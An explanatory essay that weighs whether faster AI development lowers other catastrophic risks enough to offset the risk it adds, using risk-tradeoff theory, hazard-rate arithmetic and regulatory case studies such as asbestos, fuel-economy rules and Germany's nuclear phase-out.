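# Does faster AI development lower other catastrophic risks enough to offset the risk it adds?

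## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a worldwide catastrophe, as could pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and climate change. AI differs from the other dangers because it might also protect people against them, for instance by helping scientists design vaccines or governments avoid a war. Some writers conclude that companies and governments should develop AI faster because the protection would outweigh the danger AI adds. Others think these writers badly misjudge the balance between protection and danger.

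The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined superintelligence as a mind far better than the best human minds at practically everything. He argued that if people can build one, they probably will sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point. Advanced nanotechnology is a separate danger because it might let people build terrible new weapons molecule by molecule. If superintelligence comes first and is well disposed, it could help deal with those weapons. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the weapons unaided and then still take the gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that overall risk seemed to be "minimized by implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible".

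For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Catastrophes from sources other than AI are likely enough to matter.
2. Advanced AI would make those catastrophes less likely or less deadly.
3. Getting AI sooner would bring that reduction sooner.
4. The reduction that comes from going faster is larger than the risk that going faster adds.

Someone can believe that the world is in danger and that AI would help without wanting to develop it faster. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that AI was coming. He was talking about climate and disease, and he gave this as a reason to welcome AI, not to speed it up. AI could also reduce a risk eventually even if developing it sooner would not help much. For example, an AI system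 might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still need to build a factory to make it.

Most of the difficulty lies in comparing the reduction in other risks with the risk AI adds. Bostrom's 2003 argument is strongest if superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. McAleese (2022) pointed out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an earlier arrival leaves researchers less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The lost time could cancel or outweigh the benefit of getting AI first. McAleese saw no case for speeding up AI to escape natural disasters, nuclear war or climate change, but left the question open for engineered pandemics and other new technologies.

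### Supporters and opponents

Public versions of the claim are usually less guarded than Bostrom's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported his reasoning that AI might save lives, so any pause lets people die who could have lived. A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated AI risk, went further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*: "Never developing superintelligence is a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk" (wolajacy, 2026).

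Opponents of faster AI development are just as firm. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls AI accelerationism "a position that, given the present circumstances, I find abhorrent". He is criticising Bostrom's recent work and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei has since called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (September 2026). The researcher Katja Grace thinks that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that "racing through an intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing rate, "is likely to go very wrong". The paper's reason is that some safety problems may take years or decades to solve, and a racing developer would find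 it very hard to stop for that long.

Some of these people are answering different questions. The LessWrong writer fears that a pause would scare off investors and lead to a long AI winter, so they see the choice as superintelligence now or perhaps never. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, so the choice is between superintelligence sooner and later. A very high AI risk might be worth taking if the alternative is never getting superintelligence, but not if the alternative is getting it five years later.

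In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled the others. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, and only 11% values. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers never stated. Still, the result gives some reason to hope that evidence can reduce the disagreement here, because the four premises are claims about causes and the future.

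### Target risks, countervailing risks and ancillary benefits

Regulators of medicine, food and pollution faced tradeoffs between risks long before AI. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which an effort to reduce one danger raised another, and they supplied much of the vocabulary. A target risk is "the risk that is the primary focus of risk-reduction efforts". A countervailing risk is the chance of a bad outcome from an activity "whose ostensible purpose is to reduce the target risk". For example, putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, the target risk, but leaves more germs in the water, the source of the countervailing risk. Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, reports the book's conclusion that the extra disease would probably far outweigh the gain.

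An action has an ancillary benefit, or co-benefit, when it also reduces a risk it was not meant to address. For example, American limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz give this example in their 2002 article *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, which criticizes analysts for counting the harmful side effects of regulation and leaving out the helpful ones.

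Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The table gives their names for the four resulting categories, with a regulatory example and an AI example of each. In the AI examples, someone speeds up AI to protect people from pandemics.

| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
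| **Same population** | **Risk offset.** A ban on one sweetener linked to cancer sends consumers to another sweetener linked to cancer. *AI:* systems that help to design vaccines also help an attacker to design a pathogen. | **Risk substitution.** Less chlorine in tap water means less cancer and more infection among the same drinkers. *AI:* pandemics become rarer, but AI systems that nobody can control threaten the same people. |
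| **Different population** | **Risk transfer.** One town blocks a waste incinerator, and a town with less influence gets it. *AI:* rich countries receive the new vaccines, and AI-assisted pathogens spread in countries that don't. | **Risk transformation.** Fuel-economy rules meant to cut pollution for the public lead to smaller cars and more crash deaths among drivers. *AI:* people alive now gain protection from disease, and later generations live under a permanent AI-backed tyranny. |

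The standard form of the AI claim belongs under risk substitution, since a severe pandemic and an uncontrolled AI could each affect everyone. But no single category covers the whole case, and each requires a different analysis. In a risk offset, the analyst can subtract one number of pandemic deaths from another. A substitution requires a common measure for two different kinds of disaster. When the affected population also changes, calculation alone can't settle whether it is acceptable to make one group safer by putting another at greater risk.

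### Why the labels must not decide the answer

The same fall in pandemic risk can carry any of the three labels, depending on the policy proposed. If a government speeds up AI for economic growth, lower pandemic risk is an ancillary benefit. If it speeds up AI to stop pandemics, pandemic risk is the target and AI risk is countervailing. If it slows AI down to make it safer, AI risk is the target and the pandemic risk that people still face in the meantime is countervailing.

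As an invented example, suppose that getting a certain AI capability five years earlier would cut the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 4 in 1,000 and raise the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by 3 in 1,000. Total risk would then be 1 in 1,000 lower on the faster path than on the slower one.

An analyst who counts countervailing risks but ignores ancillary benefits would advise against both speeding AI up and slowing it down, although one must be at least as safe as the other. If the purpose of speeding up is economic growth, she counts only the extra 3 in 1,000 from AI. If the purpose of slowing down is safety, she subtracts 3 for the AI risk avoided and adds 4 for the pandemic risk that remains. An analyst who counted only the welcome side effects would recommend both. Analysts can avoid both errors by adding up the changes in every risk that differs between the two timelines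 before labeling any of them a countervailing risk or an ancillary benefit.

### Hazard rates

Some estimates of catastrophic risk are chances per century, some are chances per year, and some are the chance that AI goes wrong whenever it arrives. Hazard rates make estimates for ongoing dangers comparable. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a given catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet.

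Take a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through a year without it is 0.999, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.905. So the chance that it strikes at some point in the century is about 9.5%. (Simply adding up the years would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts years after the catastrophe has already struck.)

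Suppose next that a new AI capability would halve this hazard rate, to 1 in 2,000 a year, and that a faster programme would deliver it five years early. The speed-up would then reduce the risk by 1 in 2,000 in each of those five years, or about 1 in 400 in total. From the sixth year on, the protection exists on either timeline, so later reductions in risk can't be credited to the speed-up. In this example, if an AI catastrophe would be equally bad, going faster lowers the overall risk only if it adds less than about 1 in 400 to the chance of one.

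Real hazard rates also change over time. In more recent work, Bostrom expects the ongoing existential risk from sources other than AI to rise as other powerful technologies appear, which would make each year of waiting riskier than the last.

### Three scales of harm

The condition "equally bad" hides a good deal. Arguments about AI and safety move between three scales of harm, often within a paragraph.

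An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes such events as ones "from which humanity would be unable to recover", and includes a permanent dystopia among them. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, or does comparable damage worldwide. An event can far exceed that threshold without being existential. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, which the paper estimates killed 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today. Ordinary mortality means deaths from all other causes, chiefly disease and ageing. There are about 170,000 such deaths a day, or some 62 million a year.

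Andreessen's list of what AI can fix runs from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in wartime, so it crosses from ordinary mortality towards global catastrophe and back again. A subtler case is Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That is a hazard rate of about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, then building it now rather than never lengthens the average life whenever

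(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This calculation is about ordinary mortality and does not prove that AI makes humanity safer. Nearly all of the gain comes from curing ageing, and pandemics and asteroids contribute almost nothing. Bostrom says that he counts only people now alive. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he set the existential-risk analysis aside and that a verdict on timing would need it. His survey of earlier research notes that very long delays can be best if future generations also count and the delays lower existential risk. Häggström objects to counting only people now alive and to taking such a gamble without the consent of most of the people exposed to it.

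Opponents of faster AI development can also conflate different scales of catastrophe. McAleese's comparison uses an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. That estimate excludes a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild. Anyone who compares only this estimate with the existential risk from AI therefore gives AI no credit for preventing such a war.

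## How regulators have missed, measured and overstated countervailing risks

Regulators have weighed one danger against another for decades, and in some cases researchers have since checked their estimates. Agencies have overlooked serious side effects, and critics have raised others that turned out to be tiny or doubtful. One of the most famous examples, a cholera epidemic, probably had a different cause. People who want faster AI to prevent pandemics, or slower AI regardless of its effect on pandemics, can make the same mistakes.

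### Asbestos and the products that replace it

Asbestos resists heat, which made it useful in brakes, roofing and pipes, but its fibres cause lung cancer. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule banning it from almost all products. EPA expected the ban to prevent between 148 and 202 deaths, depending on whether it discounted deaths far in the future, and to cost roughly $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in its 1991 *Corrosion Proof Fittings* decision.

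One of the judges' reasons was that some of the likely replacements for asbestos in brakes and pipes could also cause cancer. EPA had discussed substitutes when it announced the rule, but the judges held that it had failed to weigh how toxic they were. In a passage that Rascoff and Revesz quote, the court warned that the agency "inadvertently actually may increase the risk of injury Americans face". A separate worry was that banning asbestos might cause more road deaths if it made the best brake linings. The judges expected EPA to respond once somebody produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, though not to test every conceivable one.

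Most legal scholars have condemned the decision, but Masur and Posner defended it in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018). They argued that EPA's comparison of costs and benefits was seriously defective, and that judges can check whether an agency has followed the rules for such comparisons without being experts on asbestos.

The judges found EPA's analysis incomplete, but they did not find that the substitutes were worse than asbestos. Their decision also carried a countervailing risk because it left asbestos on the market. Rothschild (2024) describes the law behind the ban as long considered a dead letter, because EPA stopped trying to use it to prohibit chemicals after 1991. Congress rewrote the law in 2016. In its 2024 rule on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, EPA found that several remaining uses posed an unreasonable risk,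 including replacement brakes for cars. The court had worried in 1991 about what would happen if asbestos brakes were no longer available.

### Lighter cars

Researchers still disagree about whether the side effect of fuel-economy rules increased or reduced deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the average fuel economy that American carmakers must meet across the cars they sell. One of the easiest ways to save fuel is to build a lighter car, but people in light cars are more likely to die when they hit something heavy.

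In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), a free-market group argued that NHTSA had not properly considered this danger when it kept the standard at 27.5 miles per gallon. Judge Stephen Williams agreed, reasoning that the standard would make large cars more expensive, so some people would buy smaller ones and others would keep driving old cars with fewer safety features. Judge Abner Mikva dissented. According to Rascoff and Revesz, he did not dispute the principle but thought the agency had already considered the danger and reasonably dismissed it. NHTSA later defended the standard with a fuller explanation, which the court accepted in 1995.

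Williams relied partly on a 1989 study by the economist Robert Crandall and John Graham, who co-wrote *Risk vs. Risk*. The study estimated that the rules had made the average new car about 500 pounds lighter, and that cars from the 1989 model year would cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years. Rascoff and Revesz summarize the finding as thousands of deaths per year. The two statements agree only if every model year on the road causes the same number of extra deaths, since one model year adds about 220 to 390 deaths a year and ten together add 2,200 to 3,900. Confusing one model year with all the cars on the road can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

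A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, looked at the question again in 2002. Most members concluded that cars had become lighter and smaller in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of the rules, and that this had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. Two dissented because they thought the evidence was too weak to support such an estimate.

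Later economists paid more attention to the other vehicle in a crash. Extra weight protects the people inside a vehicle and endangers the people it hits. These effects may roughly cancel if every vehicle becomes lighter by the same proportion, but if small cars shrink while pickup trucks stay heavy, the gap in weight widens and more people die. In 2013 Mark Jacobsen estimated that the American rules, which then set separate standards for cars and light trucks, had a safety cost of 33 cents for each gallon of fuel saved. He also found that a differently designed standard could remove almost all of that cost. In 2017 Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and Kevin Roth estimated instead that the rules had reduced deaths overall, because the fall in average weight prevented more deaths than the wider spread of weights caused.

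The court was right that NHTSA needed to address the danger. But the rules' effect on safety depends on how the whole mix of vehicles would have developed without them, which nobody could have worked out from the physics of a single light car.

### Ozone as a sunscreen

Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also absorbs some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so reducing it could in principle lead to more of both. When EPA tightened its ozone limit in 1997, industry groups complained that it had left out this risk. EPA answered that the law allowed it to consider only a pollutant's harmful effects.

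In *American Trucking v. EPA* (1999), Judge Williams found it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would confine the agency to "one half of a substance's health effects". The court told EPA to consider the other half. EPA appealed other parts of the ruling to the Supreme Court, but not this one.

The effect mattered very little to the decision. About nine-tenths of the ozone in the atmosphere is in the stratosphere, far above the air the rule would clean, so even a large cut in ozone near the ground barely changes the total amount overhead. Rascoff and Revesz report that in its proposed response of 2001, EPA judged the extra melanomas and cataracts negligible compared with the health benefits of the stricter limit. In its final response, in January 2003, EPA kept the limit and said the evidence about ultraviolet light was too uncertain to justify relaxing it.

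Finding an effect "too uncertain" is weaker than finding it "negligible". In 2001, the economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht objected that EPA had made no effort to update its risk assessments in the twenty months after the court's decision. Their complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the effect was large.

### Cholera in Peru

In 1991 cholera broke out in Peru and killed about 3,000 people within a year. Later that year the journal *Nature* reported an explanation that writers on risk have repeated ever since: Peruvian officials had stopped chlorinating wells after reading American studies that linked chlorine by-products to cancer. Graham and Wiener cited the report. Rascoff and Revesz, who were writing to criticize how Graham and Wiener weighed side effects, repeated the citation in a footnote without questioning it.

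Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant investigated the story in *The 1991 Cholera Epidemic in Peru* (2005). They reviewed the literature and field investigations from two Peruvian cities, Iquitos and Trujillo, and interviewed Peruvian experts on infectious disease. They found no decision to stop chlorinating because of the by-products. Few places outside Lima had been chlorinating their water properly. Sewage leaked into drinking water, and the treatment plants and pipes were poor. Some officials had raised concerns about by-products, but other obstacles to chlorination were larger.

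The rebuttal shows that Peru can't be used as evidence that fear of a small risk had already caused a huge disaster, but it doesn't disprove the general tradeoff.

### Child seats on aircraft

American airlines let children under two fly on a parent's lap. Around 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to require child seats for them. The seats would save some children in crashes, but parents would usually have to buy an extra ticket. Some families would drive instead, which is much more dangerous than flying.

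In their 2003 paper, *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. They then calculated the share of families that would have to switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented, but didn't try to predict how many would switch.

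We also need the number of round trips families make each year. Newman and colleagues calculated that each extra dollar per family round trip would raise the cost of preventing one death by about $6.4 million. Since the rule prevents 0.4 deaths a year, each extra dollar per trip would cost families a total of about $2.56 million a year (0.4 × $6.4 million), which implies about 2.56 million round trips.

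Now let *s* be the share of those trips that families make by car because of the rule, and *c* the chance of an extra death on each such trip. The rule saves lives overall if

0.4 > *s* × 2,560,000 × *c*.

Newman and colleagues put the break-even value of *s* at about 5% to 10%. Working backwards, this means one extra death for every 320,000 to 640,000 round trips by car. Suppose the true figure is one in 480,000, halfway between. The break-even share is then 7.5%. If 2% of families switch, about 51,000 trips move to the road and cause 0.11 deaths a year, so the rule still saves 0.29 lives. If 20% switch, the extra driving causes 1.07 deaths and the rule costs 0.67 lives a year. (This simplified version leaves out the deaths in air crashes that families avoid by driving, which are too few to change the picture.)

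The threshold depends on the length of the trip, the kind of driver and how well the seats work. Newman and colleagues tried different assumptions and thought it unlikely to be above 15%. Nobody knew exactly how many families would drive, but it is quite plausible that one in ten would do so to avoid buying another plane ticket, and much less plausible if the airline provides the seat for free. In 2005 the FAA decided against the requirement because it feared that more families would drive.

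The calculation is good because the benefit is small and fairly well known, the alternative is obvious, and there are decades of data on the danger of that alternative. The same method can be used to work out how much extra AI risk would cancel a given fall in pandemic risk. But there are no comparable data on the danger of superintelligence, so a break-even value for AI is harder to compare with the actual risk.

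### Coal in place of nuclear power

In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) warned that stricter regulation of nuclear power could make people rely more on coal, which has its own dangers. Economists later had a chance to measure such a shift in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity within months and planned to close the rest.

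In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Even the largest estimates of what Germany had saved by avoiding nuclear accidents and waste were far below the cost of the phase-out.

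The number of deaths is a statistical estimate, since nobody can identify which people the additional pollution killed. But the researchers observed which plants ran, and the link between fine particles and early death is much better supported than most claims about side effects.

The choice of baseline matters more. In 2002, Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision a few months later, in 2011. The 2011 decision removed many years of nuclear power compared with the 2010 plan, but far fewer compared with the 2002 plan. And if closing reactors led Germany to build wind and solar plants sooner, the long-run toll is lower than a study of existing plants would suggest.

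### Why these errors happen

The simplest explanation is that agencies have narrow jobs. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, called the problem "tunnel vision". *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) quotes him as saying that an agency can divide up its work so that each employee's conscientious effort "carries single-minded pursuit of a single goal too far". In Sunstein's nuclear example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is responsible for reactors and the EPA for pollution from coal. An official who makes reactors safer has no authority over the coal plants that might replace them, and may know little about them.

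Sunstein adds that agencies use very different standards for acceptable risk. If one agency tolerates a cancer risk that another would forbid, the two can disagree about whether a rule that moves people from the first agency's jurisdiction to the second's is an improvement.

Some people also have no say in the decision. Graham and Wiener argue that organized groups can persuade officials to move a risk onto people who aren't taking part. Recycling lead batteries, for example, keeps lead out of landfills but exposes smelter workers and nearby residents to it. In decisions about AI, people in countries without large AI companies are in a similar position, and people not yet born can't take part at all.

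Regulation can change behaviour in ways that are hard for the agency to see. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps on medicine bottles gave parents a false sense of security, so some stopped keeping medicine out of reach. He called this a lulling effect. Rascoff and Revesz doubt the analysis behind such claims, and the chain of causes is longer than when a family drives because it can't afford a plane ticket.

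Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, points out that looking for side effects takes time and money. He argues that analysts should keep looking only while the expected benefit of avoiding errors outweighs the time and money spent, so it is reasonable to neglect some small side effects.

### Are harmful side effects more common than helpful ones?

Rascoff and Revesz survey risk tradeoff analysis, the method that Graham and Wiener named, to support their charge that it is one-sided. Viscusi, Sunstein and Judge Williams discussed the new risks that a rule might create without mentioning the other risks that it might reduce. Rascoff and Revesz found the same omission in Congress, where seventeen bills in 1995–96 mentioned "substitution risks" but the main reform bills contained nothing on ancillary benefits.

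They trace this to the origins of risk tradeoff analysis, which grew up with the deregulation movements of the 1980s and 1990s. Some laws forbade agencies to consider costs, so opponents of a rule had a reason to look for health arguments against it, including the claim that expensive rules kill people by making them poorer. The method later spread to people with no particular wish to deregulate, but they kept looking for ways that rules harm health.

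Medicine was the standard analogy for countervailing risks, since every drug has side effects. Rascoff and Revesz reply that many side effects are good. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever and now also use it to prevent heart attacks. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, but in 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy. Drug companies running trials must report a serious adverse reaction within seven days, but have no comparable duty to report unexpected benefits. Lists of known side effects may therefore overrepresent harms because people were looking for them.

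Graham and Wiener had considered this objection. They accepted that rules can produce "coincident risk reductions" but thought, for political reasons, that these would be less common than harms. In their account, an organized group that wants to get rid of a risk will willingly let it fall on people who aren't paying attention, and officials have little reason to stop it. Officials have no comparable incentive to create incidental benefits. An official who noticed such a benefit would either ask the people who stood to gain for their support or trim the rule to avoid providing the benefit without getting anything in return.

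Rascoff and Revesz dispute every step of the argument. They object that it covers only risks that move from one group of people to another, which leaves out half of Graham and Wiener's categories. Officials also usually hear from several groups with opposing interests. A group that wants a rule has reason to advertise the rule's benefits to other people, who may become allies. Trimming those benefits takes effort and is often impossible. For instance, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants may also reduce greenhouse gases, and officials cannot keep one effect and remove the other.

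Rascoff and Revesz make the stronger argument. Graham and Wiener explain well why some harms go unnoticed, but they give officials an odd motive for eliminating benefits that don't burden them. Still, Rascoff and Revesz only refute an argument that harmful side effects should be more common than beneficial ones. They don't count both kinds in a representative sample of rules, and they chose their examples, as Graham and Wiener did. Even a reliable count would not settle a particular case, because one large harm can outweigh a dozen small benefits.

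With AI, the bias could go in either direction. Companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to look for diseases it might cure, and safety researchers are paid to look for ways it might go wrong. A list of effects from either group would be a poor guide to AI's total effect.

### What Sunstein proposed and what American guidance now asks

Sunstein wanted agencies to be free to consider the risks that their own rules create, unless Congress clearly said otherwise. He wanted courts to treat a decision that raised total risk as "arbitrary or capricious", the legal ground on which American judges can overturn an agency's action. He also wanted Congress to order agencies to minimize net risk, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major rules, to make reducing overall risk one of its main goals.

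Sunstein thought that regulators should consider more than the expected number of deaths. People also care whether they chose a risk, whether it is spread fairly, and whether it could cause a catastrophe or fall on future generations. He thought that regulators should take such judgments seriously when people have reflected on them. All of these concerns bear on AI, so two timelines with the same number of expected deaths need not be equally acceptable.

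Graham and Wiener suggested a "primary care" agency, perhaps in the White House, that would look at a problem as a whole and refer parts of it to specialist agencies, as a family doctor does. Rascoff and Revesz expected less from the White House and the courts, which they thought heard mostly about a rule's harms. They wanted agencies themselves to look for the benefits before anyone challenged the rule.

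People from both sides later ran OIRA. Graham led it from 2001 to 2006, and in 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, issued Circular A-4, its guidance on how agencies should analyze their rules. Under the circular, agencies should consider important ancillary benefits as well as countervailing risks, and hold both to the same standard of evidence as a rule's direct effects. Rascoff and Revesz had demanded nearly the same thing a year earlier. Revesz ran OIRA for the last two years of the Biden administration, and in November 2023 OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 circular with a longer one.

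The replacement lasted little more than a year. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025. OMB returned to the 2003 version in February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley 2025). The economists who had criticized the 2023 version mostly objected to other things. For example, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) questioned its low discount rate for future effects and its proposal to give extra weight to benefits for poorer people. He thinks the 2003 circular still provides useful guidance, though he would have liked a broader one.

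The instruction to look for both good and bad side effects therefore still stands, at least on paper. More recent changes have concerned procedure. In October 2025 OIRA told agencies how it would speed up its review of deregulation (Sidley, *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance*, 2025). In July 2026 it issued guidance meant to make it easier for the public to take part in its reviews (Petersen, *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*, 2026). This could help people whose interests are usually overlooked, if they know that a review is happening.

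Agencies may not follow this guidance. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accuses the Trump administration's agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. Repealing a rule carries a countervailing risk because the harm the rule was preventing can return. Graham and Noe argue that courts increasingly expect agencies to show that their rules do more good than harm, and a decision to repeal a rule can fail that test as easily as a decision to issue one.

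### Habits of the better estimates

The child-seat and nuclear studies both begin with what people would do instead. Families would drive, and power companies would burn coal. Once an analyst has named the alternative, she can look up how dangerous it is. She can't yet do this for the claim that AI will prevent pandemics, because it leaves out who would do what differently, and when.

She also has to count only the difference the decision makes. Wiener gives the example of workers who die in accidents while cleaning up toxic waste sites. Critics have counted those deaths against the cleanup, but the same people would otherwise be doing other jobs, some of them dangerous, so the cleanup is responsible only for the extra risk. It would be the same mistake to credit faster AI development with a vaccine, or blame it for a weapon, that people would have made anyway.

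Combined figures can hide the part of a problem that most needs fixing. Wiener cites government figures from the 1990s on airbags in American cars. Driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Together, they had saved 1,664 people and killed 51, a ratio of more than 30 to 1, but the ratio for passenger-side airbags alone was about 5 to 1.

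Good analysts also doubt their own examples. Wiener's list of risk tradeoffs ranges from flood barriers to police chases, but he says the list is meant to show how common such tradeoffs are and that some of the claims are "no doubt exaggerated". Each claim needs its own evidence. The Peruvian story lasted so long partly because it fitted neatly into such lists, where nobody had much reason to check it.

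Regulators may also have options that avoid trading one risk for another. Making a powerful airbag weaker means it kills fewer children but also saves fewer adults. Wiener's answer was a "smart" airbag that could do better for both. He calls a change that reduces both risks at once "risk-superior". An AI policy that sped up the tools that protect people from pandemics, without bringing forward the systems that people fear they can't control, would at least reduce the risk from pandemics without raising the risk from AI.

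## Stating the decision: what is sped up, by how much, and compared with what

Even if AI reduces pandemic risk, speeding up its development can be a bad idea, because a speed-up adds protection only between the earlier arrival date and the later one. Anyone who proposes a speed-up has to say how long that period is and what would happen during it.

Newman and colleagues could estimate the effect of child seats because the FAA's choice was so definite: require them or don't. Proposals about AI are rarely that clear. To test one, an analyst needs to know:

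1. The capability: what the AI would be able to do.
2. The actor: which company, country or group of countries would go faster or slower.
3. The lever: more computing power (usually called compute), more money, lighter rules, or a decision not to pause.
4. The shift: how much earlier or later the capability would arrive.
5. The baseline: what everyone would have done otherwise.

The word "AI" covers both programs that predict the shapes of proteins and systems that could take over an AI company's own research. Advancing protein prediction by a year might help vaccine designers without bringing an uncontrollable system any closer, but the same advance in automated research would bring nearly everything closer, including the dangers.

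It matters who speeds up AI, because some country or company will have the capability first. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that once modelled the effects of faster AI, noted that overall risk could rise or fall depending on which one it is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

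Different measures speed up different things. Lighter rules on the use of AI in hospitals could spread existing systems without making anyone's next model arrive sooner, whereas more compute for training would bring the next model sooner without spreading existing ones. The choice of measure also affects what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that an international slowdown could leave a large stock of idle chips, which developers could use to advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. A five-year slowdown therefore might not simply shift ordinary progress back by five years.

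Under the assumptions in Open Philanthropy's model, the benefit of getting safe AI sooner is at least proportional to the size of the shift. The model used a 2008 survey in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI at 14%. Spread evenly over 85 years, that is about 0.16 percentage points a year. If safe AI ended all those dangers, getting it one year sooner would avoid 0.16 points of risk, and ten years sooner would avoid 1.65. The post's writer had little confidence in the survey.

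The benefit stops being proportional to the speed-up when faster AI development could change the order in which technologies arrive. Open Philanthropy gives the example of AI due in 2050 and molecule-by-molecule manufacturing due in 2060. Getting AI sooner wouldn't reduce the dangers of that manufacturing, because AI would arrive first anyway. If the manufacturing were instead due in 2050 and AI in 2052, speeding AI up by three years would put it first and might remove most of the danger. McAleese calls this "reordering". It still leaves less time for alignment.

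The baseline has to include the projects and policies already under way, which is easy to get wrong with pauses. Defeating a proposed pause speeds up AI development, and benefits such as new vaccines, only if a government would otherwise have imposed the pause.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to safety-related work.

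In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the delay would be only about one-eighth as long as the pause.

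Most of the delay disappears because research continues. Anthropic's staff can still improve their algorithms, run experiments and train existing models further, and pretraining can use what they have learned when it starts in January. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang".

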